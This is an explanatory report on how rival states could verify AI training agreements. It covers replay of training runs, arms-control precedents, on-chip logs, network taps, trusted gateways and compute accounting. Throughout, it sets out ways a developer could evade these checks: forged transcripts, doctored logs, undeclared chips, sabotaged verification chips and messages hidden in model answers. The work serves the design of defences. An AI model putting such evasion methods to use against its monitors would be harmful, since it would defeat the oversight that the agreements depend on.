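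In the table, replay appears in two of the four proposals that mainly survey verification methods and set no limit on training. Of the four that do set a limit, only MIRI's draft includes it. Yet three of those four (MIRI's, Aguirre's and Miotti's) would have an authority approve certain runs before they start, and approval is worth little unless someone then checks that the approved run is the one that took place. MIRI's draft could use replay for this check, and Aguirre's proposal could use a cryptographic proof. Miotti and colleagues include neither, and rely on inspectors, licences for developers, identity checks by the companies that rent out chips, and switches that can disable the hardware.

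### Why some agreements do without replay

Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain why some proposals leave re-running out, but the alternatives suggest several reasons.

Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing a ban on large-scale training by limiting the connections between chips. They would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Large-scale training splits each batch of data among many groups of chips, which then have to share their gradients, so the slow connections would hinder it. Inference needs no such exchange, since each group can answer its own users.

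Sending gradients takes far more bandwidth than sending text. A gradient for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second. For a run with as many steps as Open-1B's, just sending gradients once per step would take four years. The same link could carry about 30 million tokens of text per second. Inspectors can check the cables by eye and leave cameras to make sure nobody changes them.

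Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could introduce such limits in less than a year, without seeing any code. Replay, by contrast, requires the Prover to put its code and weights on a cluster that its rival has helped to build. Scher and Thiergart expect that in a serious international race, this could be among the most sensitive information a government has, on a par with the location of its nuclear weapons. But the slow cables may rule out permitted work with images and video, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Five of the eight proposals still include such limits. One of these, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, uses neither re-running nor proof of training.

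Other agreements would have inspectors read the records without repeating the computation. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, including satellite images and chips that report forbidden uses. Inspectors who visit an AI developer would interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review code. At data centres, they would also examine transcripts, along with activity logs from the chips. The paper cites Shavit for the logs but doesn't mention re-running the computation.

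This kind of audit needs less technology than replay, but it is easier to fool. A complete and plausible transcript can still be false, and Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as a way to evade data-centre inspections. They hope to cover the gaps in each method by combining several. For example, a whistleblower might tell inspectors which records to distrust, or a developer's spending might not match its declared projects. This may be enough to expose a large secret project with many staff and suppliers. It seems less promising for a declared run whose developer has quietly altered the data, because the staff, chips and bills would look the same as in an honest run.

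A government can also demand that the chips stay off. With no workload to check, it only has to verify whether the machines are drawing power, which Scher and Thiergart consider easy. They regard a shutdown as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because it stops useful work as well as dangerous work.

Slow cables and switched-off chips can enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but they provide no information about the data or methods used to train a permitted model. An agreement that sets conditions on data or methods needs replay, or some other proof of how the developer trained the model.

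## What do arms-control inspections show about checking declarations?

Replay is a way of checking a declaration, and states have checked one another's declarations about weapons for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how they have done this for nuclear weapons and compares it with Shavit's plan for monitoring chips. Baker later led the RAND report described in the previous section. The table describes four kinds of inspection. The last comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), whose inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

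| Inspection | What the state declares | What inspectors check | Notice | What inspectors may see | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Its nuclear material and where it is | The accounts, and a random sample of containers | Usually 24 hours or more | Declared plants and their layout, with an escort | Questions, new measurements, a special inspection, then the UN Security Council |
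| INF factory gates | Its missiles, their size and location | Every outgoing load big enough to hold a banned missile | None, as monitors live on site | The loads, but not the inside of the factory | The two governments argue, and either can leave the treaty |
| START I and New START | Number, type and location of long-range missiles and bombers | Declared sites, up to a yearly quota | Short | Missiles and bombers, with warheads under covers | The same as for INF |
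| CWC challenge inspection | Chemical weapons, and plants that handle listed chemicals | A site that another member names, declared or not | As short as possible | The area inside an agreed perimeter | The treaty's Executive Council considers the findings |

### Sampling, gates and quotas

The IAEA's work is the closest to replay because it combines operators' records with random sampling. Plant operators keep books on their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation, and send some samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched material that inspectors have already counted. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, more than 24,000 seals verified, and nearly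 1,400 cameras.

To decide how many containers to measure, the agency starts from the smallest loss that matters, which it calls a significant quantity. For plutonium this is 8 kg, roughly enough for one weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency wants a 90–95% chance of detecting such a loss. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. If the state empties eight cans, inspectors have to check about 250 to have a 90% chance of finding one, but a quick weighing is enough. If the state takes 100 g from each of 80 cans, inspectors only have to check 28 for the same chance, but they need instruments that can reliably detect a 10% loss. Inspectors therefore make many rough measurements and a few precise ones.

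A Verifier could combine replays with tests that need little computing in the same way, as the RAND report recommends. The 8 kg threshold is harder to copy. (Critics say it is too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight.) The Verifier can name an amount of hidden computing that matters for a limit on the size of runs, but it often can't set a similar threshold for a rule about data, since even a few hidden examples can matter.

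The agency also times its visits to detect a loss before the state could finish a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, its goal is to do so within one month. In July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2026) reminded Iran that a check of its declared stock was overdue. Replay has the same timing problem. If the Verifier checks once a year and a forbidden run takes a month, the Prover may have had the model for eleven months before the check.

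Inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty didn't need to estimate quantities, because the treaty banned every land-based missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors never went inside the factories, but fences and sensors forced large objects through a few gates, where the inspectors measured them and, if necessary, X-rayed them.

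Gate monitoring is closer to a network tap than to replay, and it worked because missiles are big. By contrast, the weights of Open-1B take up about 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each and would fit on a memory stick. New START's negotiators dropped gate monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. The only serious accusation of secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START I or New START came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. The United States later withdrew from the INF Treaty.

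START I and New START limited long-range weapons without banning them, so each side had to count what the other had. The quotas in these two treaties and the INF Treaty ranged from 10 to 28 inspections a year. Even so few inspections could expose a false declaration because the declarations were detailed. If Russia had declared only a national total, American inspectors would have had to count the missiles at many of its bases to disprove it. Since Russia declared a number for each base, they could disprove its declaration by finding a wrong number at one base. A training transcript gives a Verifier the same advantage because each checkpoint is a separate claim that one replay can disprove.

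### The inspection that nobody requests

Most chemical weapons inspections check declarations too. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014. Inspectors make these routine visits to sites the state has declared, with the state's cooperation.

Challenge inspections are meant for everything else, and any member can demand one at a site in another member's territory. The rules, which the Federation of American Scientists has published online, require the OPCW to send a team as soon as possible. Yet by 2021, 24 years after the treaty took effect, no member had requested one. The OPCW has held exercises, including a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001.

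States have suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for such an inspection. In April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

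States hold back from requesting challenge inspections partly because they have less confrontational options. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members ask the Executive Council to clarify a doubtful situation, and they can request a special session of all members if that doesn't resolve the matter within 60 days. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that when the OPCW's staff first formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, they relied on a separate investigation team. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put more weight on politics, because a challenge inspection needs a state willing to make a formal accusation, and states hold back when a great power backs the suspect.

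They therefore suggest that under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. Random replay also avoids the problem, because it checks every Prover without anyone having to make an accusation. However, someone still has to name an unlisted building before inspectors can search it.

### North Korea's plutonium

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA had to judge both in 1992, when North Korea submitted its first inventory of nuclear material. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) recounts that North Korea declared about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, and said it had separated this from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990.

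Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled the fresh plutonium. Laboratories could use the wipes to date the work because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, reaching about 5% of the amount of plutonium-241 after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

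The plutonium and the waste didn't match either, although they had supposedly come from the same rods. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they were like two gloves from different pairs, so there must be more plutonium and more waste somewhere (IAEA, 1993). North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some officials thought North Korea's account of how it ran the reactor could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the ones from the glove boxes.

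The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms. To find out, inspectors asked to visit two sites that looked like waste stores. Satellite pictures showed that North Korea had buried the lower floor of one and covered the other with earth and trees. North Korea said that both were military sites and refused. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The board did not have to prove that any material had gone into weapons to make these findings.

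When North Korea unloaded the reactor in the spring of 1994, the IAEA wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions, which would have revealed the reactor's history. North Korea instead unloaded the rods quickly and offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which position a rod had come from. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency has never been able to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

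The samples from North Korea are encouraging for replay. North Korea's account didn't match physical traces that depended closely on what had really happened, and weights depend just as closely on the data and settings that produced them. But a failed replay would show only that the transcript is false, not what the Prover trained instead. To find that out, the Verifier would need more records, which the Prover might withhold or destroy. *SciCheck* lets the trainer delete checkpoints that aren't drawn for checking. In a treaty, that could destroy evidence the Verifier needs, as unloading the reactor did in North Korea. It would be safer to make the Prover keep every checkpoint until the Verifier has closed the case.

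### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq also accepted IAEA inspections but still came close to building nuclear weapons. It used secret facilities, some of them next to buildings it had declared. Other states discovered how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The inspectors had been checking declared material, as the agreement required. Baker's explanations for this gap are that negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, doubted that most states could build a whole fuel cycle on their own, and thought governments would never accept searches everywhere.

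In about fifty years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under these safeguards, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities. Apparently the checks on declared plants were good enough that states cheated elsewhere. If replay works, cheaters would probably move forbidden runs to undeclared chips, perhaps in the same building as the declared ones.

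After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, which oblige states to declare more and give inspectors access to almost any location, where they can wipe surfaces to look for nuclear particles. The IAEA found man-made uranium at three undeclared places in Iran that inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. But the agency still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look, and it remains much harder to establish that a declaration is complete than that it is correct. For 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but could conclude this only about the declared material in another 61.

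Computing leaves no physical trace comparable to uranium dust. A chip used for a forbidden run last year looks like any other chip once its memory has been cleared, unless it has a log of the run. This is a good argument for the snapshots in Shavit's plan, or for some other record that the Prover can't erase.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

New START inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how they were built. The host opened the front of the missile and put soft covers over the warheads, so that inspectors could count the objects but not see their details.

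An inspector can't tell by looking at a covered object whether it is a real warhead or a dummy. A radiation measurement could show the difference, but it would also reveal secrets about the design. An information barrier is a device meant to let inspectors check the object without learning those secrets. A detector takes the measurement inside a sealed box, a small computer compares it with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light.

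Both sides have reason to distrust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector worries that it shows green regardless of what it measures. Letting both sides examine the electronics helps but is not enough, because chips can be sabotaged in ways that ordinary optical inspection would miss. Researchers have done this by slightly changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuitry. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative and demonstrated prototypes, but no arms-control treaty has yet relied on one.

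Shavit's trusted cluster reports only a pass or a fail, so it acts as an information barrier for AI models. Its electronics are harder to trust than those of a warhead detector, which needs very little computing and can be fairly simple, because a replay needs racks of modern AI chips. But a cluster is easier to test. Inspectors can feed it as many true and false transcripts as they like and check whether it classifies them correctly, without needing a real warhead for each trial. Such tests would expose a cluster that always reports a pass, but not one that does so only on a secret signal.

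### How far the comparison holds

Baker is cautiously optimistic. States have told rivals where their missile bases are and let foreign inspectors stand next to warheads, and the IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. He argues that, with two preparations, checking AI through its chips would be no harder than what states have already managed. One is to start with a limited system that can grow. History supports this, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

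The other preparation is to develop inspection methods that are private, secure and affordable. This is a demanding goal, since the long effort on information barriers had much the same aim for a far simpler device. Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so their record is weaker evidence than it sounds.

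Training is easier to check than weapons in one respect, because a training transcript, unlike a warhead, can be copied exactly. Two clusters can re-run the same segment independently, and a third can repeat it if the Prover disputes the result. But each copy increases the risk that the weights will leak, and a replay requires the real weights, whereas inspectors can count warheads while they are covered.

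Weights are also very easy to hide, as is plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so his inspectors looked for the waste. The bulky parts of AI are the chips and their power supply, so it makes more sense to watch those than to search for models. Deleting a model also proves less than destroying a missile, because a Prover that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have another copy.

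Honest mistakes can also make a replay fail. Suppose an honest segment fails once in 1,000 times, because of a faulty chip or a setting that somebody forgot to record. A Verifier that replays 20 segments from each of 1,000 runs a year would still get about 20 false alarms. It can't treat them all as violations or ignore them. Repeating the replay will clear up faults in the Verifier's own machines. But if the chip that made the error was the Prover's, every replay will differ from the record, just as it would if the Prover had lied.

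The IAEA routinely deals with this kind of uncertainty. Blix told the Security Council that errors in declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. Under a replay agreement, the Verifier could similarly ask the Prover for an explanation, replay the neighbouring segments, and then request more records, reporting the Prover only if it still can't confirm the transcript. This takes patience, as it does for the IAEA, which for 2021 was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol had undeclared material or activities.

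Andersson Sundén and colleagues doubt that existing inspectorates could simply take on AI. A chemist can determine whether sarin is present, but the same computing cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge what a model can do. Inspection rules for chemical weapons have been in place since 1997, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. Pay is another obstacle, since IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

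They instead propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They base this partly on a dataset of 33 treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The inspectors could replay declared training runs when they arrived, as long as the Prover had committed to its records before the monitoring detected a problem.

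## What records and hardware access do inspectors need?

A successful replay shows that a transcript is internally consistent, but not that the Prover's chips did the work it describes. The transcript might come from another data centre, or someone might have forged it while the chips were carrying out a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore need a second record, made while the chips were working, that the Prover can't alter afterwards. They can then demand a transcript that reproduces this record.

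Power meters give only a rough total of the work. A more detailed record can come from inside the chips, from the cables between machines, or from the cables that leave the building:

| Source of the record | What it captures | Whom the Verifier must trust | Does it suit existing chips? | What is unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | Code, data and weights | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some have the features, but with weak security | Resisting an owner who has the chip in hand |
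| Cables between machines | Gradients, checkpoints and intermediate results | The makers and guards of the taps | Yes on optical fibre; copper needs new hardware | The volume of data, and showing that only the declared code ran |
| Cables leaving the building | Requests, answers and files | Its own hashing device, and the guards | Yes | Work whose results stay inside, and messages hidden in a model's answers |

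### Logs from inside the chip

Shavit's weight snapshots are one kind of on-chip log. Baker and colleagues describe a fuller one, in which the chip signs a certificate for each job that shows which code and data produced which model. This relies on secure boot, the same kind of signature check that Shavit's plan uses to keep unapproved firmware off a chip. A Prover could throw away the certificates for forbidden jobs, so the chip would also keep a running count that its owner can't reset. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes verifying which chips were connected during a run, which helps check claims about the run's size.

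A chip's built-in security features give the most direct evidence of what it did. But this evidence comes from the same chip that does the work, and the Prover has plenty of time to attack it. Such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's security technologies that became known in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after they have made the chip.

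Inspectors could strip a sample of chips layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Even if the scans matched the design perfectly, they would show only that the factory followed it. The designer may also be on the Prover's side, so someone would still have to check the design for back doors.

If the security features fail, owners may have to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. At the same price, replacing the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion, though newer chips provide more computing for the money. An agreement that had to start soon would need another source of evidence, and inspectors could add on-chip logs as owners replaced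 their chips through routine upgrades.

### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The closer it sits to the chip, the more it captures and the harder it is to install. Baker and colleagues estimate that traffic between neighbouring chips, or between a chip and its memory, runs at terabytes per second. These connections are proprietary, and manufacturers often build them into the same package as the chip. Between servers, the traffic is around 100 gigabytes per second and the equipment is easier to modify, but a tap there misses the data that chips within the same server send each other.

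Optical fibre is easier to tap than copper cable. Naci Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) explains that a simple glass splitter can divert some of the light in a fibre without delaying the rest. A tap on copper, which is common over the few metres inside a rack, has to read the electrical signal and send it on again. Cankaya expects such a tap to need at least a year of development before anyone could manufacture it.

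A single tap on a full 100-gigabyte-per-second link would collect about 240 petabytes during a run as long as Open-1B's. Nobody could store all the traffic in a data centre, so the taps inside it have to record random samples, which Cankaya estimates would add 0.2–1.5% to the data centre's cost. Hashing reduces how much data the Verifier has to keep, but the Prover must still be able to produce the original data behind each hash. The Prover could regenerate training traffic from the transcript instead of storing it, as long as the run is reproducible to the last bit.

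Some chips can encrypt the data they send one another, which can make the taps useless. The Prover would have to turn this encryption off or share the keys with machines that it supervises. Even if the traffic is readable, showing that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

Traffic at the edge of the building is much lighter than traffic inside it. A cluster of 100,000 chips answering users at full capacity sends out about 40 gigabytes per second, less than a single busy link between its servers carries. Cankaya estimates that tapping the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre.

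### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A Prover who builds the tap at the edge could use it to leave things out of the record, and a Verifier who builds it could use it to steal secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway in which each side checks the other's electronics.

All traffic passes through the gateway, which sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the outer encryption. The sender can choose some of the numbers in each packet's header and could use them to hide a message. The port number, for example, could carry about 15 secret bits per connection. The first part of the gateway, called an active warden, overwrites these numbers with random ones. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a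 code.

Neither side can pick the random numbers alone, because it could hide messages in them. Instead, each side's device chooses a number and sends a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random.

The second part of the gateway, which belongs to the Verifier, hashes packet contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the Verifier along a fibre. A glass splitter on the fibre gives the Prover a copy, so the Prover can recompute the hashes from its own records and check that no secrets went out with them. The Prover's device re-times the hashes on their way out, and the Verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed them.

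The Verifier could work out a short message from its hash. If each hash covered a single token, the Verifier could hash all of the about 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful text of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time prevents this.

The Prover must also keep the data behind the hashes. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a year of answers from 100,000 chips would take up 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

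The gateway exists only as a design, and it covers the traffic of models that serve users. Its largest remaining leak is through the models' answers. When a replay tolerates small rounding differences, a Prover can choose between answers that would both pass, and so hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At full output, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would close the leak, so reproducible computation is at least as important for the gateway as it is for the Verifier.

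### Who controls the trusted cluster

The Verifier holds only hashes, so someone still has to open the real data and re-run the work on a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues divide control of that cluster between the two sides. The Verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines so that it can trust the results. The Prover controls the surrounding room, where it blocks cable and radio connections, watches the operators' screens and searches people as they leave. It also limits how much information leaves, and checks the content when it knows which tests the Verifier is running.

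The weak point of this arrangement is that the Verifier may want the same kind of chip that the Prover used, since other chips round differently, and that kind may come from the Prover's own industry. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes around 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, the 13 hours of replay in the earlier Open-1B example would take about 15 years on the same amount of hardware. The Verifier could instead have the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's chips, and accept an approximate match.

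### From a request to a verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines taps and a trusted cluster in one system for rivals such as the United States and China. It is a working draft from MIRI, and it invites experts to point out mistakes. Its main example follows a single request to an AI model:

1. The request enters a monitored group of chips through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap handles both as part of one stream of bytes.
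2. The tap hashes the stream in pieces. Both sides receive the hashes and note the time, and the Prover recomputes them.
3. The Prover keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to regenerate them, and lists which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice into an audit room inside the Prover's data centre, over a link that carries signals in one direction only.
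5. The Prover supplies the data behind those hashes. The room contains at least three small clusters: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the request.
6. Each cluster then tests whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list. If the clusters agree, both sides receive the verdict.

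The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the Verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false.

A Prover that can't produce data matching a hash fails outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides investigate. If the clusters disagree, no verdict is released, but the Verifier's cluster could still leak one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya suggests agreeing beforehand on how many such failures to tolerate.

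The overview advises researchers to put much less effort into developing a chip that both rivals could trust. Work on information barriers for warheads has succeeded only with extremely simple devices, but even a tap on an optical cable needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to trust only parts without any logic, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which they can examine under a microscope or send to a laboratory. Baker and colleagues instead propose that both sides vet one simple, open design for the tap until each is satisfied.

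Each side still needs a computer it trusts, but a computer simple enough to trust fully is too slow to run a large model. Cankaya therefore pairs a small, secure computer with fast AI chips that nobody has to trust. The small computer sends the chips the inputs but not the result that the Prover claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't simply copy that result. It then compares the chips' output with the claimed result.

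The Prover supplies the inputs, though, and might hide the expected answer in them for a sabotaged chip to find. The main protection is to buy the clusters' parts from different suppliers, so that one act of sabotage doesn't affect them all. But then the clusters round differently, so they have to imitate the Prover's order of additions in software to get identical results. Cankaya has done this for a language model with 4 billion weights, with software he had not yet optimised for speed. The software imitates only the arithmetic, which is easier than imitating the whole chip.

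### What training would add

The tap sees both a request to a model and the answer, which comes within seconds. It captures less of a training run, which can last for weeks and mostly takes place inside the cluster. The monitored area for requests can be a group of a few hundred chips, but for training it might have to be the whole cluster, because all the chips normally share gradients. A tap at the cluster's edge would record the training data going in and perhaps, weeks later, the finished model coming out. To replay a short segment, the Verifier also needs the checkpoints in between.

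The Prover could send every checkpoint out through the gateway. This would be easy for Open-1B, which would send 16 gigabytes about every 50 minutes, or roughly 5 megabytes per second. But the tap would then prove only that the checkpoint existed at that time, not that these chips had computed it.

Taps on the internal networks that carry gradients and checkpoints would provide stronger evidence. Cankaya expects these taps would need to sample the light at random, and engineers have not yet established whether optical splitters work well enough at such speeds. A sampled gradient could serve the same purpose as one of Shavit's weight snapshots. Baker and colleagues list agreement with such samples as one of the extra constraints that could expose a false transcript.

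The Prover would also have to keep more records. To re-run a request exactly, inspectors need the model's weights, the chip type, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Re-running a training segment exactly requires the equivalent details in addition to the usual transcript.

### How far inspectors may go

A tap is useless if the Prover can run a second cable around it, so a system that trusts fewer chips needs more physical security. In Cankaya's overview, the two sides continuously monitor the perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who enters the data centre, including what they touch. Inspectors also check seals, sensors and optical parts at random.

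MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers more intrusive searches, in which inspectors would arrive unannounced and could open servers, X-ray components, or take hardware to a laboratory and destroy it. If they took apart 300 randomly chosen servers and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the servers contained hidden equipment, provided they would have recognised it. The paper leaves open whether even destructive searches would find the best-hidden devices. The accompanying enclosures, sensors and jammers would cost an estimated 1% or less of the price of the cluster, but opening servers also interrupts the work running on them.

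The Prover will worry that the inspectors are spies. Baker and colleagues suggest following nuclear inspections, where the host's staff accompany inspectors throughout, and having inspectors read the monitoring devices on site. Cankaya adds that teams from different backgrounds could keep watch on one another. The proposals ask hosts to accept very different amounts of access:

| Proposal | Presence at the data centre | What inspectors may examine |
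|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Regular checks of randomly chosen chips, there or at a neutral site | Serial numbers, stored hashes and signs of tampering |
| Scher and Thiergart | Visits, with cameras left behind | Chips and the cables between groups of chips |
| Wasil and colleagues | Visits to data centres and developers | Staff, documents, transcripts, chip logs and perhaps code |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors on site | All code and data for runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and checkpoints on request |
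| Baker and colleagues | Escorted visits | Taps and sensors, with a closer look at a random sample |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Physical monitoring, which the design assumes but doesn't specify | Hashes of the traffic; the paper sets no rules for searching the building |
| Cankaya's overview | Continuous monitoring and random inspections | Entrances, cables, seals, sensors and optical parts |
| MIRI's post on side channels | Guards and unannounced inspections | The inside of servers, including hardware that inspectors take away and destroy |

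## How is replay combined with compute accounting?

A Verifier who has replayed every declared run still doesn't know what the chips did the rest of the time. With compute accounting, the Verifier estimates how much computing the known chips did, or could have done, and subtracts the declared work to see whether enough is left for a forbidden run. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought compute accounting could be ready within a year, but rated its feasibility only medium.

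Accounting needs replay because the subtraction is only as good as the declared total, which a Prover could otherwise pad with invented runs.

Compute accounting also helps replay, because forging a transcript takes computing. Baker and colleagues point out that if the Prover must explain every chip-hour, a forger can use at most about as much computing as the declared run would have taken. That makes the problem more like proof-of-learning than like Shavit's harder version, in which a state might use twice as much computing as the run. The argument is a little circular, since a Prover might declare the forging itself as some other job. It also fails if the Prover has chips that the Verifier doesn't know about.

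Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for compute, based on how long the chips were active, how much electricity they used, or the pattern of their activity.

### Counting chip-hours

The simplest method assumes that the Prover did its declared work efficiently. The Verifier counts the hours for which chips were active, for instance with electricity meters on the servers, and compares them with

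chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work uses. Training never reaches 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Verifier can calculate the number of declared operations from the transcript, because training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token. It can check this number with measuring software while it replays a segment.

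Suppose a rule bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft treaty does. A Prover runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100. The Prover declares permitted work totalling 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and replay confirms it.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over | FLOP the remainder could hold |
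|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.14 million (99%) | 0.06 million | 0.07 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 6.25 million (87%) | 0.95 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 5 million (69%) | 2.2 million | 4 × 10²⁴ |

The chips and the declared work are the same in every row. An honest Prover whose chips averaged 35% would give the Verifier the same figures as a dishonest Prover whose chips reached 50% and who used the time saved for a forbidden run.

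In this example, each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the limit. The Verifier would therefore have to know the achievable utilisation to within about four points. With 100,000 chips over a year, a single point corresponds to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or thirty times the limit. Counting chip-hours can enforce a limit only if the limit is large compared with the total compute all the Prover's chips can perform.

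Unexplained remainders also add up from month to month, so the Verifier has to keep a running total. A Prover with 8 × 10²³ FLOP unexplained each month would pass in any one month, but it could save a checkpoint, continue training the next month and reach 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Achievable utilisation is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of AI work, and say that training commonly reaches about 50%. But honest runs can fall far short of that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. If the Prover in the example honestly averaged 18% and the Verifier assumed 40%, more than half of the chip-hours would be unexplained.

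Making a run exactly reproducible can lower utilisation further. Training Open-1B took about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the six-operations rule, roughly 3% of what its 48 H100s could have done in 28 days at full speed. The figure is this low partly because fixing the order of every addition slowed training about fivefold. A Verifier that insists on exact replay may therefore make its own compute accounting harder.

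If the Verifier assumed a very high utilisation to be safe, honest Provers would fail verification. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilisation from similar runs and theoretical models of the workload. The Verifier could also help Provers reach that level, perhaps for a fee, since greater efficiency would save them money.

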